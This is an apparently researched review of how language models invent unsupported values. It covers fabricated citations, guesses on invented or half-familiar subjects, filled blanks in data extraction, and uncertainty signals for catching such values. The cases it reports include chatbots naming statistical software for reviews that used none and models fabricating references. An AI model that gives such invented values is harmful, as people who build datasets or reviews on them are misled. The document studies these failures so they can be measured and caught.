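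Few datasets contain invented subjects, so the results matter mainly if models treat rare subjects the same way. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare ones (at most 15 appearances in the text collection) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts and at 0.322 with those on common ones. A model that describes invented concepts is therefore likely to answer questions about rare ones too. The correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, or how many answers about rare concepts were wrong.

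The models that declined to answer most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common ones, so part of their good performance came from general caution. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which models declined to answer, and found that 17% still contained false or made-up information about related subjects.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Song, where Luna supplied no occupation, age or country for people who shared only a celebrity's first name or surname. But Wang and Song's prompts included a document, an instruction to use only that document and an explicit option to decline, while Jung and Gonen's had none of these. The models also differ, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the prompts, but a model doesn't have to invent details when a name is unfamiliar.

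### References on well-known and obscure subjects

Academic references are useful for studying familiarity because anyone can check whether a paper exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025. Major depressive disorder is the best known and most studied of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder is the least. For each disorder, the model wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. The researchers then searched for all 176 references.

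| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The share of fully correct references falls steadily as the disorders become less well known, but the share of fabricated ones is about the same for the two least known disorders. The prompt asked for at least 20 references, which made the model more likely to keep generating them after it ran out of papers it had learned in training.

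The 176 references provide less evidence than 176 independent references would, because they come from only six reviews and references within a review aren't independent. One review, on digital treatments for binge eating disorder, contained 11 of the 17 fabricated references for that disorder. Fabrication rates also weren't consistently higher for specialized topics, since the general review had the higher rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

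Of the 33 fabricated references that came with a digital object identifier (a permanent link to a publication), 21 linked to a real article on an unrelated subject. A program that tested only whether the link worked would have accepted those 21.

A paper's citation count is a more direct indicator of how often it appears in training data. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found that accuracy rose strongly with citation count. For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced details almost word for word. The output format had no option for "I don't know", and extraction templates often lack one too.

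*GhostCite* (2026) found that the valid references models repeated most often were famous papers. The share of fabricated references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, but some also appeared after the models' training data ended, so familiarity alone may not explain the trend.

Newer models still fabricate references when they can't search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models on topics in neurological intensive care in March 2026. They turned search off and told the models not to fabricate. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The rates also varied between topics, but the researchers didn't rank the topics by familiarity and had only ten references per model per topic.

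### Filling gaps in public tables

Imputation means estimating every missing value in a table, so unlike in extraction, a model has no reason to leave a cell blank. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with six other methods. They removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the values from 20 public tables and nine generated by a program, then measured how well each method restored the deleted values.

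The table shows the typical error as a fraction of a column's range, so lower is better. MICE and missForest are standard methods that predict each column from the others. "Random" means every value was equally likely to be missing, and "high" means larger values were more likely to be missing. The figures for the public data are averages over the three deletion rates.

| Method | Public, random | Synthetic, random | Public, high | Synthetic, high |
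|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.322 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.225 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.429 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.437 | 0.425 |

The two language models did best on public tables. On synthetic tables, they did worse than the standard methods when values were missing at random and about as well when high values were missing. Results for individual synthetic tables varied widely, so small differences there mean little.

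Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the advantage doesn't extend to private data, but they didn't test any private tables. The columns of a synthetic table have no real-world meaning, unlike those in a hospital's unpublished records. A model that has never seen those records may still know how age relates to blood pressure.

At least two kinds of memory could explain the results on public tables. The model may have learned about the subject in training, or it may have memorized the table itself, and only the first would help with new data. Memorization is a serious possibility because the researchers chose the public tables by asking Gemini to suggest datasets, and their prompts identified each one. The set includes Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many tutorials, and language models did well on it.

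Another result counts against memorization as the whole explanation. No language model beat the standard methods at any deletion rate on the Wisconsin breast cancer table, which is also widely used for teaching. Mangussi and colleagues attribute this to the table's large number of columns, since the models received only 40 rows and ten columns at a time. Splitting the table this way could have disrupted either kind of memory.

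The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations. A better test would remove the dataset's name, change some of the values and add tables that were unpublished when the models' training ended. If accuracy fell sharply on the altered copies but remained high on the unpublished tables, the models would be using both kinds of memory. Until someone runs such a test, people with private data can delete some known values from their own table and see how well a model restores them.

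The study's claim about hallucination is also weak. It measures hallucination by how often a model failed to return a valid table, which was 14.94% of the time for GPT-4.1 Nano and never for Claude or Gemini. This measure doesn't count plausible wrong numbers in valid tables.

### What current models know and how often they guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, measures how often current models guess when they rely on memory alone. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a set of 3,000 open questions that models answer once, without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

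Let A be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and W the share it answers wrongly. The benchmark reports two further figures:

hallucination rate = W / (1 − A)

net score = 100 × (A − W)

Questions the model declined or only partly answered count toward 1 − A. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer. The net score uses the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of L = 1.

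Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so W is 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Combining the two formulas gives its accuracy as (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. The table converts these results into shares of all questions, with some rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
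| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

The model that answers the most questions correctly also has a hallucination rate of 69%, meaning that it guesses on 69% of the questions it doesn't get right. It answers 22% of all questions wrongly, and these wrong answers are about a quarter of the full answers it gives. For Gemini, wrong answers are given to 5% of all questions and make up 7% of full answers.

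The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, or from 69% to 71%. Someone comparing models for a particular job should therefore calculate the shares of correct and wrong answers first. If a correct value earns one point and a wrong value has three deducted, Fable scores 0.02 per question and Gemini 0.45. If nine are deducted, Fable scores −1.30 and Gemini 0.18, so Fable would do better by leaving every cell blank.

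Models have improved quickly on both measures. On the benchmark's first version, Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy was 57%, from GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the top accuracy is now 68% and Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Across 86 models, results on public and private questions were almost identical, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the scores.

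Artificial Analysis also reports results by domain, scaling each domain separately from the worst model to the best. These results can help a law firm choose a model for legal questions, but they don't show whether models in general know more about law than about health, so they provide little evidence about the effect of familiarity.

### Half-familiar subjects

The chance that a model invents a value is the chance that it answers multiplied by the chance that its answer is wrong. The model usually answers questions about familiar subjects and is seldom wrong, while on unfamiliar subjects it may decline, but the answers it does give are nearly always wrong. If a subject is only half familiar, the model could answer often and also be wrong often.

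Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about famous scientists and gets 3% of those answers wrong, so it invents values for about 3% of all the questions. For half-familiar scientists, it might answer 70% and get 40% of those wrong, inventing values for 28%. For unknown scientists, it might answer 10% and get nearly all of those wrong, inventing values for about 10%. With these made-up numbers, half-familiar scientists are the worst case. But if the model answered 80% of questions about unknown scientists, as Gemma 3 12B would going by Jung and Gonen's results, unknown scientists would be the worst case. Half-familiar subjects are therefore most dangerous for models that reliably decline questions about unfamiliar ones.

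The internal evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this plausible, since recognizing a name can switch off a refusal even if the model knows nothing else about the person. There is little direct evidence on how often it happens. The closest test with documents is Wang and Song's, which used names one edit away from a celebrity's. Luna connected 79% of these names with the celebrity in the recognition test, but it used the celebrity's details for only about 1% of the texts that omitted those details. This suggests that misspellings rarely cause the problem, but it's less informative about a minor scientist whose name is right but whose biography the model barely knows.

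*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that involve choosing between two scientists. The models made errors less often when at least one of the scientists was in the top 1% by fame. One GPT setting, for example, had an error rate of 5.1% on these questions and 10.9% on the rest. This shows that fame helps, but not whether errors peak at intermediate levels of fame, because the comparison only separates the top 1% from everyone else.

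When a model is only partly familiar with a topic, it may cite real papers but get their details wrong. In Linardon and colleagues' results, half of the references on body dysmorphic disorder were real papers with an error, such as the wrong year or volume. These errors are harder to notice than a fabricated paper because a quick search finds the title. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes facts that are absent from the training data from facts that are present but underlearned, and suggests that in both cases the model will give a wrong answer however the prompt is worded.

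Models can also give false values for familiar subjects. *HACK* (2025) studies wrong answers to questions that a model has enough knowledge to answer correctly, and tries to provoke them with prompts that contain typing errors, assign the model a persona or imply that a low score is acceptable. The experiment with scientists suggests that a strong association between a person and an institution or award can also cause errors by overriding the detail that decides the question. An audit sample of mostly well-known subjects would catch some of these errors, but it would probably make the unsupported values in the rest of the dataset look more accurate than they are.

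## Blank fields in data extracted from documents

Data extraction forms often have fields for information that a document doesn't contain, even when the subject is familiar. Whether such a field stays blank depends partly on the software around the model, which can push the model to supply a value or can delete one that the model shouldn't have supplied.

### From document to database row

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, describe a working extraction pipeline. It reads papers on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones, and by January 2026 it had added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications to a public database. It uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and has five steps:

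1. **Document.** A program finds a relevant paper and converts the PDF to text.
2. **List of fields.** The request includes a schema, which names the fields to fill and the type of value each one takes. The fields for a solar cell include its efficiency, its area, the material of each layer and the humidity during stability tests.
3. **Output in a fixed format.** The model returns JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. JSON has a special value, null, for a blank.
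4. **Validation.** Software checks whether the output fits the schema. If it doesn't, the program sends the error message back to the model and asks again, up to three times. Other checks then look for numbers that are physically impossible or don't appear in the paper.
5. **Database row.** The remaining values go into the database with a link to the paper.

### How software pushes a model to fill a blank

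If a schema requires a field and accepts only a number as its value, the model has no valid way to leave the field blank. A schema can require a field to appear in the output and still accept null as its value.

Many providers offer a strict output mode that enforces the schema while the model writes. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token v is

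P′(v) = P(v) / (sum of P(u) over all u in A)

Suppose a report gives no mean age, and the model gives null a probability of 90%, a number starting with 4 a probability of 4%, and numbers starting with 3 or 5 a probability of 3% each. If the schema accepts only numbers, the probabilities become 0%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The model would probably have left the cell blank, but the schema forces it to write an age, and the finished row doesn't show that this happened.

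Retries can have a similar effect without strict mode. If the model returns null and the validator rejects it, the model receives an error message saying that the field requires a number, and the easiest way to pass validation is to make one up. Retrying makes sense when the output has a syntax error such as a missing bracket, but if the fact is missing, it only repeats the request until the model supplies a value.

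Examples in the request can also push a model to fill in fields that should be blank. If every field in a sample record has a value, the model has no example of a correct blank. The image experiments by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this matters, since training only on questions with suitable images made their model answer almost every question about unsuitable ones. An example in a prompt has a much weaker effect than training, but including a record with some blanks takes little effort.

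A database column that doesn't accept blanks may store a null as 0 or "false". The dataset then contains an unsupported value even though the model correctly returned null.

### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are both named *ExtractBench*. Contextual AI released one in February, with 35 documents and schemas of up to 369 fields. LlamaIndex released the other in July, with 370 documents, and LlamaIndex's own product ranks first on it.

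The February paper *ExtractBench* distinguishes a null from a field that is absent from the output. It also usefully separates missed values, which leave out true information, from filled blanks, which can add false information.

Its headline results mostly concern a more basic problem, the failure to produce valid output. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output in only 107 of 210 attempts, and 4.6% of fields passed. No model produced valid output for company filings with the 369-field schema, which accounts for 84% of the fields scored. Without those filings, the pass rate was 28.0%, and among valid outputs it was 72.9%.

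Strict output mode lowered the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés. It also lowered GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements from 86.9% to 70.0%, but raised its pass rate on research papers from 0% to 32.3%. The researchers suggest that strict mode hurts results because a model having difficulty can no longer skip a field or restructure its answer. They didn't test this explanation separately. The comparison measures validity and accuracy, not how often strict mode turns a blank into an invented value.

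The July *ExtractBench* credits correct blanks and scores systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are correct) with recall (the share of expected values that the system found). For single fields, filling a blank lowers precision and recall by the same amount as missing a value. If a form has 80 completed fields and 20 blank ones, a system that misses ten values and a system that fills ten blanks with invented values both score 90%, but only the second adds false data.

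The table shows F1 scores for five of the 14 systems, which the researchers ran in June and July 2026. Codex and Claude Code are agents that can write and run programs to read a document. The last column gives the number of documents for which each system returned any output.

| System | All documents | Dense documents | Over 50 pages | Output returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.4% | 370 of 370 |
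| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.4% | 78.9% | 370 of 370 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 336 of 370 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 80.5% | 27.9% | 327 of 370 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 366 of 370 |

Dense documents are mostly forms full of labels, boxes and blanks, and the researchers say the typical failure on them is inventing values for blank fields. But a document with no output scores zero, so a low score on dense documents doesn't show that a system invents values. Claude Code's overall score would be about 96% if it counted only documents for which the system returned output, although the documents it failed on were probably harder than average. On long documents, the main problem was omission. Gemini had 83.7% precision but 26.5% recall because it stopped before the end of long lists.

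A system can score high and still invent values. In the forms that people checked by hand, about 84% of fields have a marked location on the page, and most of the others are blank. If 16% of fields are blank, a system could invent values for three in ten of them and still score about 95% if it got everything else right.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a health insurer's payment notice gives a status for each claim, such as "approves" or "denies", but leaves the status of the individual services blank. Datalab, a commercial extraction product, copied the claim's status into the blank field below it. GPT-5.4 Nano filled the same fields with text from a heading. These values are hard to catch because the words appear on the page, and "approves" is a plausible status for a service.

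Checking against the answer key may also miss some errors of this kind. For ordinary business documents, the researchers accepted a value as a candidate for the key if several extraction systems agreed on it. If every system inferred the same unsupported value, the key could include it. The key for the scanned forms is more reliable because a person reviewed every field.

### Sensor details that papers never gave

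*Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* (Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly count the blank fields that a model filled in. In November 2025, the researchers gave 20 papers to GPT-4o, all from health research that used devices such as air-quality monitors. They asked for 38 attributes of each sensor, from manufacturer to warranty. They told the model to return "N/A" for missing information, but described several fields as yes or no. Two experts read the same papers and found 36 sensors.

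GPT-4o missed seven sensors entirely. For each of the other 29, the researchers calculated the share of the 38 attributes that GPT-4o filled without support. The median was 2.63%, or one attribute, and the mean was 3.54%. Eleven sensors had no unsupported values, and four had four each.

GPT-4o's rate of unsupported values is higher when calculated over only the true blanks, or only the cells it filled. The rates for the 29 sensors add up to 39 unsupported values. The experts found only 289 reported values across all 36 sensors, so at least 813 of the 1,102 cells for these 29 should have been blank. GPT-4o filled at most 4.8% of the cells that should have been blank. Unsupported values are a larger share of the filled cells because the papers reported so little. Even if GPT-4o returned all 289 reported values, about 12% of the values in the table (39 of 328) would have no support in the papers.

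The count of unsupported values is uncertain. Four sensors have four unsupported values each, but each also has an accuracy of 97%, which allows only one error among 38 attributes. The experts also accepted a few of the model's plausible inferences and changed the answer key to match. Some of these may be recalled values, which a stricter key would have counted as errors.

### Software for papers that used none

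Forero and Nieminen (2026) give a smaller and more extreme example in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*. They asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which statistical software five medical articles had used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that used no statistical software, but the chatbots named a program in six of their eight answers about them. For one review, ChatGPT answered R 3.3.0 and SAS 9.3, and Gemini answered SPSS 25.0, with version numbers that made the answers look as if they came from the article.

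The researchers supplied the articles' identification numbers, so the chatbots may never have opened the text. If so, the errors resemble the mirages in Asadi and colleagues' experiment, where models described images that nobody had attached. Five articles are too few to estimate an error rate, and without knowing the model versions, it's hard to say whether current chatbots would make the same errors.

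The wrong answers look like guesses based on popularity. Gemini named SPSS for four of the five articles, and SPSS was also the most common program in Forero and Nieminen's later survey of 1,740 articles, where 37.1% used SPSS and 8.9% named no software. A model that always answered "SPSS" would be right more often than one that always gave any other answer, but it would also enter SPSS for articles that name no software.

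For the survey, the researchers had Gemini and Claude write a program that searches the full text of each article for known software names. The program might pick up a name that an article mentions for another reason, but it can't report a name that isn't in the text. This approach works for any field with a short list of possible values that authors write in predictable ways.

### When omissions outnumber inventions

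In systematic reviews, researchers extract the same details from every study on a question. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models on 36 studies for Japanese guidelines on sepsis. They ran the tests in May and June 2024, so the results are for models more than two years old. Each model filled 504 cells about the studies' backgrounds and 208 about outcomes such as deaths. The table gives the number of errors in the first session with the standard prompt.

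| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 108 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 149 | 31 | 12 | 3 |

The models left out 298 values that were in the documents and fabricated 19, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Fabricated values made up 0.9% of all cells. Across all models, missing and incorrect values accounted for 91.4% of errors.

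The low number of fabrications doesn't show that the models handled blanks well. The guideline group had selected these studies because they addressed its questions, so most of them probably reported the requested details. If only 5% of cells had no value to find, and all 19 fabrications fell in those cells, the models would have filled 18% of the blanks. Gemini left out 136 of its 208 outcome values even though they were in the documents, yet it also had the most fabrications, so frequent omissions aren't a sign of caution.

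Asking a model to review and improve its answer had mixed effects. In the first session, it cut Gemini's fabricated background values from 11 to 1 and its missing outcomes from 136 to 73. But GPT-4o's missing outcomes rose from 62 to 77, and its fabrications barely changed.

Most earlier studies don't report enough data to work out how often a system filled a blank field. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, reviewed 117 publications, 17 of which investigated large language models. Only 18 of the 117 reported the necessary counts of true and false positives and negatives. The review also found that studies of language models tended to report their results less completely than earlier work.

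Of the 117 publications, 112 covered tools developed for randomized trials. A form designed for trials may have fields for how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients were in each group. Some of those fields should be blank for a study that only followed a group of people over time. Tests on trials alone give a model few chances to fill such fields wrongly, so the error rates from these tests may not apply to a mixed collection of documents.

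### Low overall rates and rare fields

An overall error rate averages over common and rare fields, which can hide columns where most of the values are wrong. Let r be the share of documents that report a field, and let g be the chance that the model fills the field when it should be blank. If the model returns every reported value, the share of values in the column that lack support is

(1 − r)g / (r + (1 − r)g)

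The next table applies this formula to the sensor study. The share of sensors with each attribute comes from Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues. The table assumes that the model fills 4.5% of the blanks in every field, which is roughly the study's average rate if the seven missed sensors had a typical number of blanks. The actual rate probably varied between fields.

| Attribute | Sensors with a reported value | Share of the column's values without support |
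|---|---|---|
| Model name | 83.3% | 1% |
| Manufacturer | 61.1% | 3% |
| Power source | 16.7% | 18% |
| Price | 2.8% | 61% |
| Battery type | 0% | 100% |

Only about 3.6% of all cells in the dataset are wrong, but most of the prices and all of the battery types are unsupported. In the real study, 13 of the 38 attributes, like battery type here, had no reported value for any sensor, so any value in those columns was unsupported.

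Real fill rates could be higher in some rare fields than in others, because a model can guess that a portable monitor has a rechargeable battery more easily than it can guess a patent number. Measuring each field's rate requires a large sample. At a rate of 4.5%, 36 sensors would produce fewer than two errors per column.

Fields that are rarely filled in have few values to check. If a column has only five values for several hundred documents, a person can look up all five in the source documents. A random sample of cells would probably miss them, because most cells in that column are blank.

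### What a plausible value can still get past

One of the safeguards in Shabih and colleagues' solar cell database searches the PDF for every number the model extracts and deletes any it doesn't find. The search allows for different ways of writing a value, so an efficiency of 21.3% passes if the text contains 21.3, 0.213 or 21%, and 0.548 volts passes if the text contains 548.

Searching the paper for each extracted number removes many invented numbers, but a match doesn't establish that the paper reports that number for that field. For example, a model might enter 50% for the humidity during a stability test when the paper never gives the humidity. The value could pass if the paper mentions a layer 50 nanometers thick. Round numbers are the most likely to pass this way, and they are also natural guesses. The search covers only numbers, so an invented material name needs a different check,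 such as comparing the value with a quoted passage.

The search can also delete a supported value. If a paper gives three of a cell's four main measurements, the fourth follows from a formula:

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

Under standard light, a solar cell with a current density of 24.0 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.10 V and a fill factor of 80% has an efficiency of 21.1%. The context is enough to calculate this efficiency, but the search may delete it because the paper never states it.

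As another safeguard, the pipeline uses the same formula to discard any device whose reported efficiency differs from the calculated one by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the model took an efficiency of 19.5% from a different cell in the same paper, the gap of 1.6 points would reveal the mistake. This is a strong check because papers often describe many similar devices, but it works only if all four values are present. It also can't test fields outside the formula, such as humidity or annealing time.

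Range checks are weaker. They generally catch misplaced decimal points and wrong units, but a language model's guesses tend to be typical values, which pass. The pipeline excludes efficiencies of 27.5% or more and voltages of 1.56 volts or more, mainly to keep other types of device out of the database, so it would not exclude an invented efficiency of 20%.

After these checks, 99.6% of the automatically extracted devices satisfy the efficiency formula, compared with 82.2% of those in an older, hand-compiled database. But the pipeline enforces the formula before it adds a device, so a high figure is almost guaranteed. The older database also contains averages over several devices, which needn't satisfy the formula even if copied correctly.

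Shabih and colleagues also tested the model without these checks on 20 papers and found that its precision was above 90% in every category. They calculated precision only for fields where both the model and the answer key had a value, so it didn't count as an error when the model filled a field that the key left blank. The database could therefore be very accurate on what papers report and still contain unsupported values for information the papers don't give.

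Because the pipeline deletes some values, an empty cell can mean that the paper doesn't report the value, that the model missed it, or that a check removed it. A database can distinguish these cases by storing the reason for each blank. Anyone who later wants to fill the gaps can then return only to the papers where a value might exist.

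## Uncertainty signals in the model's answers and activations

Range checks and number searches miss invented values that look typical. Another way to find them is to use an uncertainty signal, a number from the model's output or activations that should rise with the chance that a value is wrong. Most of these signals measure how strongly the model favors one answer, which depends only partly on whether the document supports that answer.

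### Token probability

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For a request x and an answer of T tokens, the usual score is the average log-probability:

(1/T) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)]

Averaging stops long answers from looking uncertain just because they contain more tokens. Token entropy, a related signal, measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens it could have written at a given step.

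The average log-probability depends heavily on which tokens it includes. Suppose a model writes the age 43.2 as "43", "." and "2", with probabilities of 0.35, 0.99 and 0.98. The average, converted back to a probability, is 0.70, although "43" had a probability of only 0.35. If the calculation also includes 20 brackets and field names that were nearly certain, the average rises to 0.95. For data extraction, it makes sense to score only the tokens of the value and to look at the least probable one.

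*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives another reason to focus on a few tokens. In an answer from Qwen3.5 9B, token entropy was near zero at most steps but rose sharply at the few where the model settled the answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.2 on the correct answer at the step where the model settled on the wrong one, a sign of some uncertainty. Looking at the alternatives would have been less useful for the remaining wrong answers, because the correct answer had little probability.

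Token probability works better for some kinds of question than for others. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia questions, but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Models learn these misconceptions from their training text and can repeat them while assigning the tokens high probability.

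The signal also flags too many correct names and numbers. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labeled 18,785 words and phrases in biographies written by GPT-3.5 and scored them with the token probabilities of 17 models. Correct names and numbers often looked uncertain because many others could have fit. All the methods did badly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the items were false, with F1 scores of about 0.2. Many datasets have error rates in that range. Comparing cells within one column, instead of comparing ages with surnames, should reduce the number of correct values flagged but not improve the poor performance when errors are rare.

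*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relationship between entropy and accuracy reversed on questions about citations, and that an entropy cutoff set for one subject does not transfer directly to another. A confident "I don't know" has low entropy, just like a confident answer, so low entropy for "not reported" indicates only that the model had high confidence in that response.

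### Confidence that the model states

Asking a model how sure it is requires only an extra field in the output. An October 2026 experiment by Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues, reported in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, shows both the use and the limits of these self-ratings. Seven models labeled bioassays, which are laboratory tests of a substance's effect on a biological system. The models read each record's title, description, comments and protocol, and chose one of five formats, such as a test on living cells or on purified molecules. They then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

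The researchers compared the labels for 1,097 records with those in ChEMBL, a curated public database. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B ever rated their confidence in a label as medium. Those labels disagreed with ChEMBL 33% and 100% of the time, respectively, while high-confidence labels disagreed at most 5% of the time.

Neither model can have given many medium ratings. GPT-OSS disagreed with ChEMBL on 4.4% of all records, so it gave at most about 48 medium ratings. By the same reasoning, Claude gave at most about 120. A high rating also adds little information, because the models disagreed with ChEMBL on only 2% to 5% of records overall.

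Some of the disagreements are probably due to errors in ChEMBL. Most of the models disagreed with ChEMBL on 43 records, and on 17 of these their label matched the one in BARD, a smaller database whose curators checked labels more thoroughly. The models also made confident mistakes. For one test on malaria parasites, several models quoted the evidence that the parasite is a single-celled organism but then chose "cell-based" instead of "organism-based".

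A second task, choosing among 12 detection methods, is more relevant to thin context. A senior curator reviewed 11 disputed records and judged that six didn't contain enough information to identify the method. Every model that returned a valid answer for these six rated its confidence as low but still supplied a label, because the prompt required exactly one category and had no "undetermined" option. For one record with little more than a title, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose "fluorescence" because such tests typically use it.

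In these six records, the low ratings marked cells that should have been blank. A researcher who kept only the labels would lose this information. Six records are too few to show how reliable the ratings are. An explicit option to leave a cell blank would be simpler than relying on ratings.

Another method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as a confidence score. This can distinguish between answers that a three-level confidence scale would group together, but it often works poorly. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.78.

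### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that has no basis for a value may give a different one each time it is asked, so a simple signal of uncertainty is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues is the smallest version of this method, since it compares only two answers. The method needs some randomness in how the program picks tokens, because a program that always picks the most probable token will produce nearly identical answers.

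Software can easily compare numbers and categories once it has standardized the units and spelling. A researcher can also compare answers from different models. On one of the six bioassay records without enough information, the seven models chose four different methods, so their disagreement revealed that information was missing. But models can make the same mistake, as they did with the malaria parasite.

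Free text is harder to compare because two answers can use different words for the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solves this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. **Sample answers.** Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers.
2. **Group them by meaning.** Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
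3. **Find each group's probability.** Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group.
4. **Calculate the entropy.** If p_c is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose a researcher asks ten times for the mean age in a report. Five answers give 43.2 in various wordings, three give 45 and two say that the report doesn't give an age. The groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

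SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the calculation uses natural logarithms. With ten answers, the count-based score ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all differ in meaning. A method that compared exact wording could also give 2.30 here if no two answers had identical wording. The score applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't show whether 43.2 or 45 is the better value.

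Grouping can also make correct answers look inconsistent. For a question about when a television service launched, the judge put two correct answers, "1998" and "1 October 1998", in separate groups because only the second gives a day. In a column for years, converting each answer to a year before grouping would avoid this false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and question set, using models such as Llama 2 and Falcon. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The version that uses only counts performed similarly. The researchers left out the supporting passages to make the questions harder, so the models had to answer from memory. The results therefore don't show how well the method finds unsupported values in data extracted from documents.

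### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, whether the answers are right or wrong. A model that always enters "SPSS" when an article names no statistical software would therefore look completely certain.

Repeated sampling can miss an invented value if the model gives it consistently, which is especially likely when the value is typical. Suppose a model invents 60 ages, and in 40 cases it gives the same plausible age in every sample. Repeated sampling can flag the other 20, but it can't distinguish those 40 from ages that the model correctly copied every time. Recalled values are also hard to catch, because a model that has memorized a celebrity's occupation will probably give it consistently.

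Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling, and they call these confabulations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite case, in which a model answers wrongly under every rewording of the question. If at least one rewording produces the right answer, the paper calls the original error a semantic illusion. Rewording a question might expose some errors that repeating one prompt would miss, but not errors that persist under every rewording.

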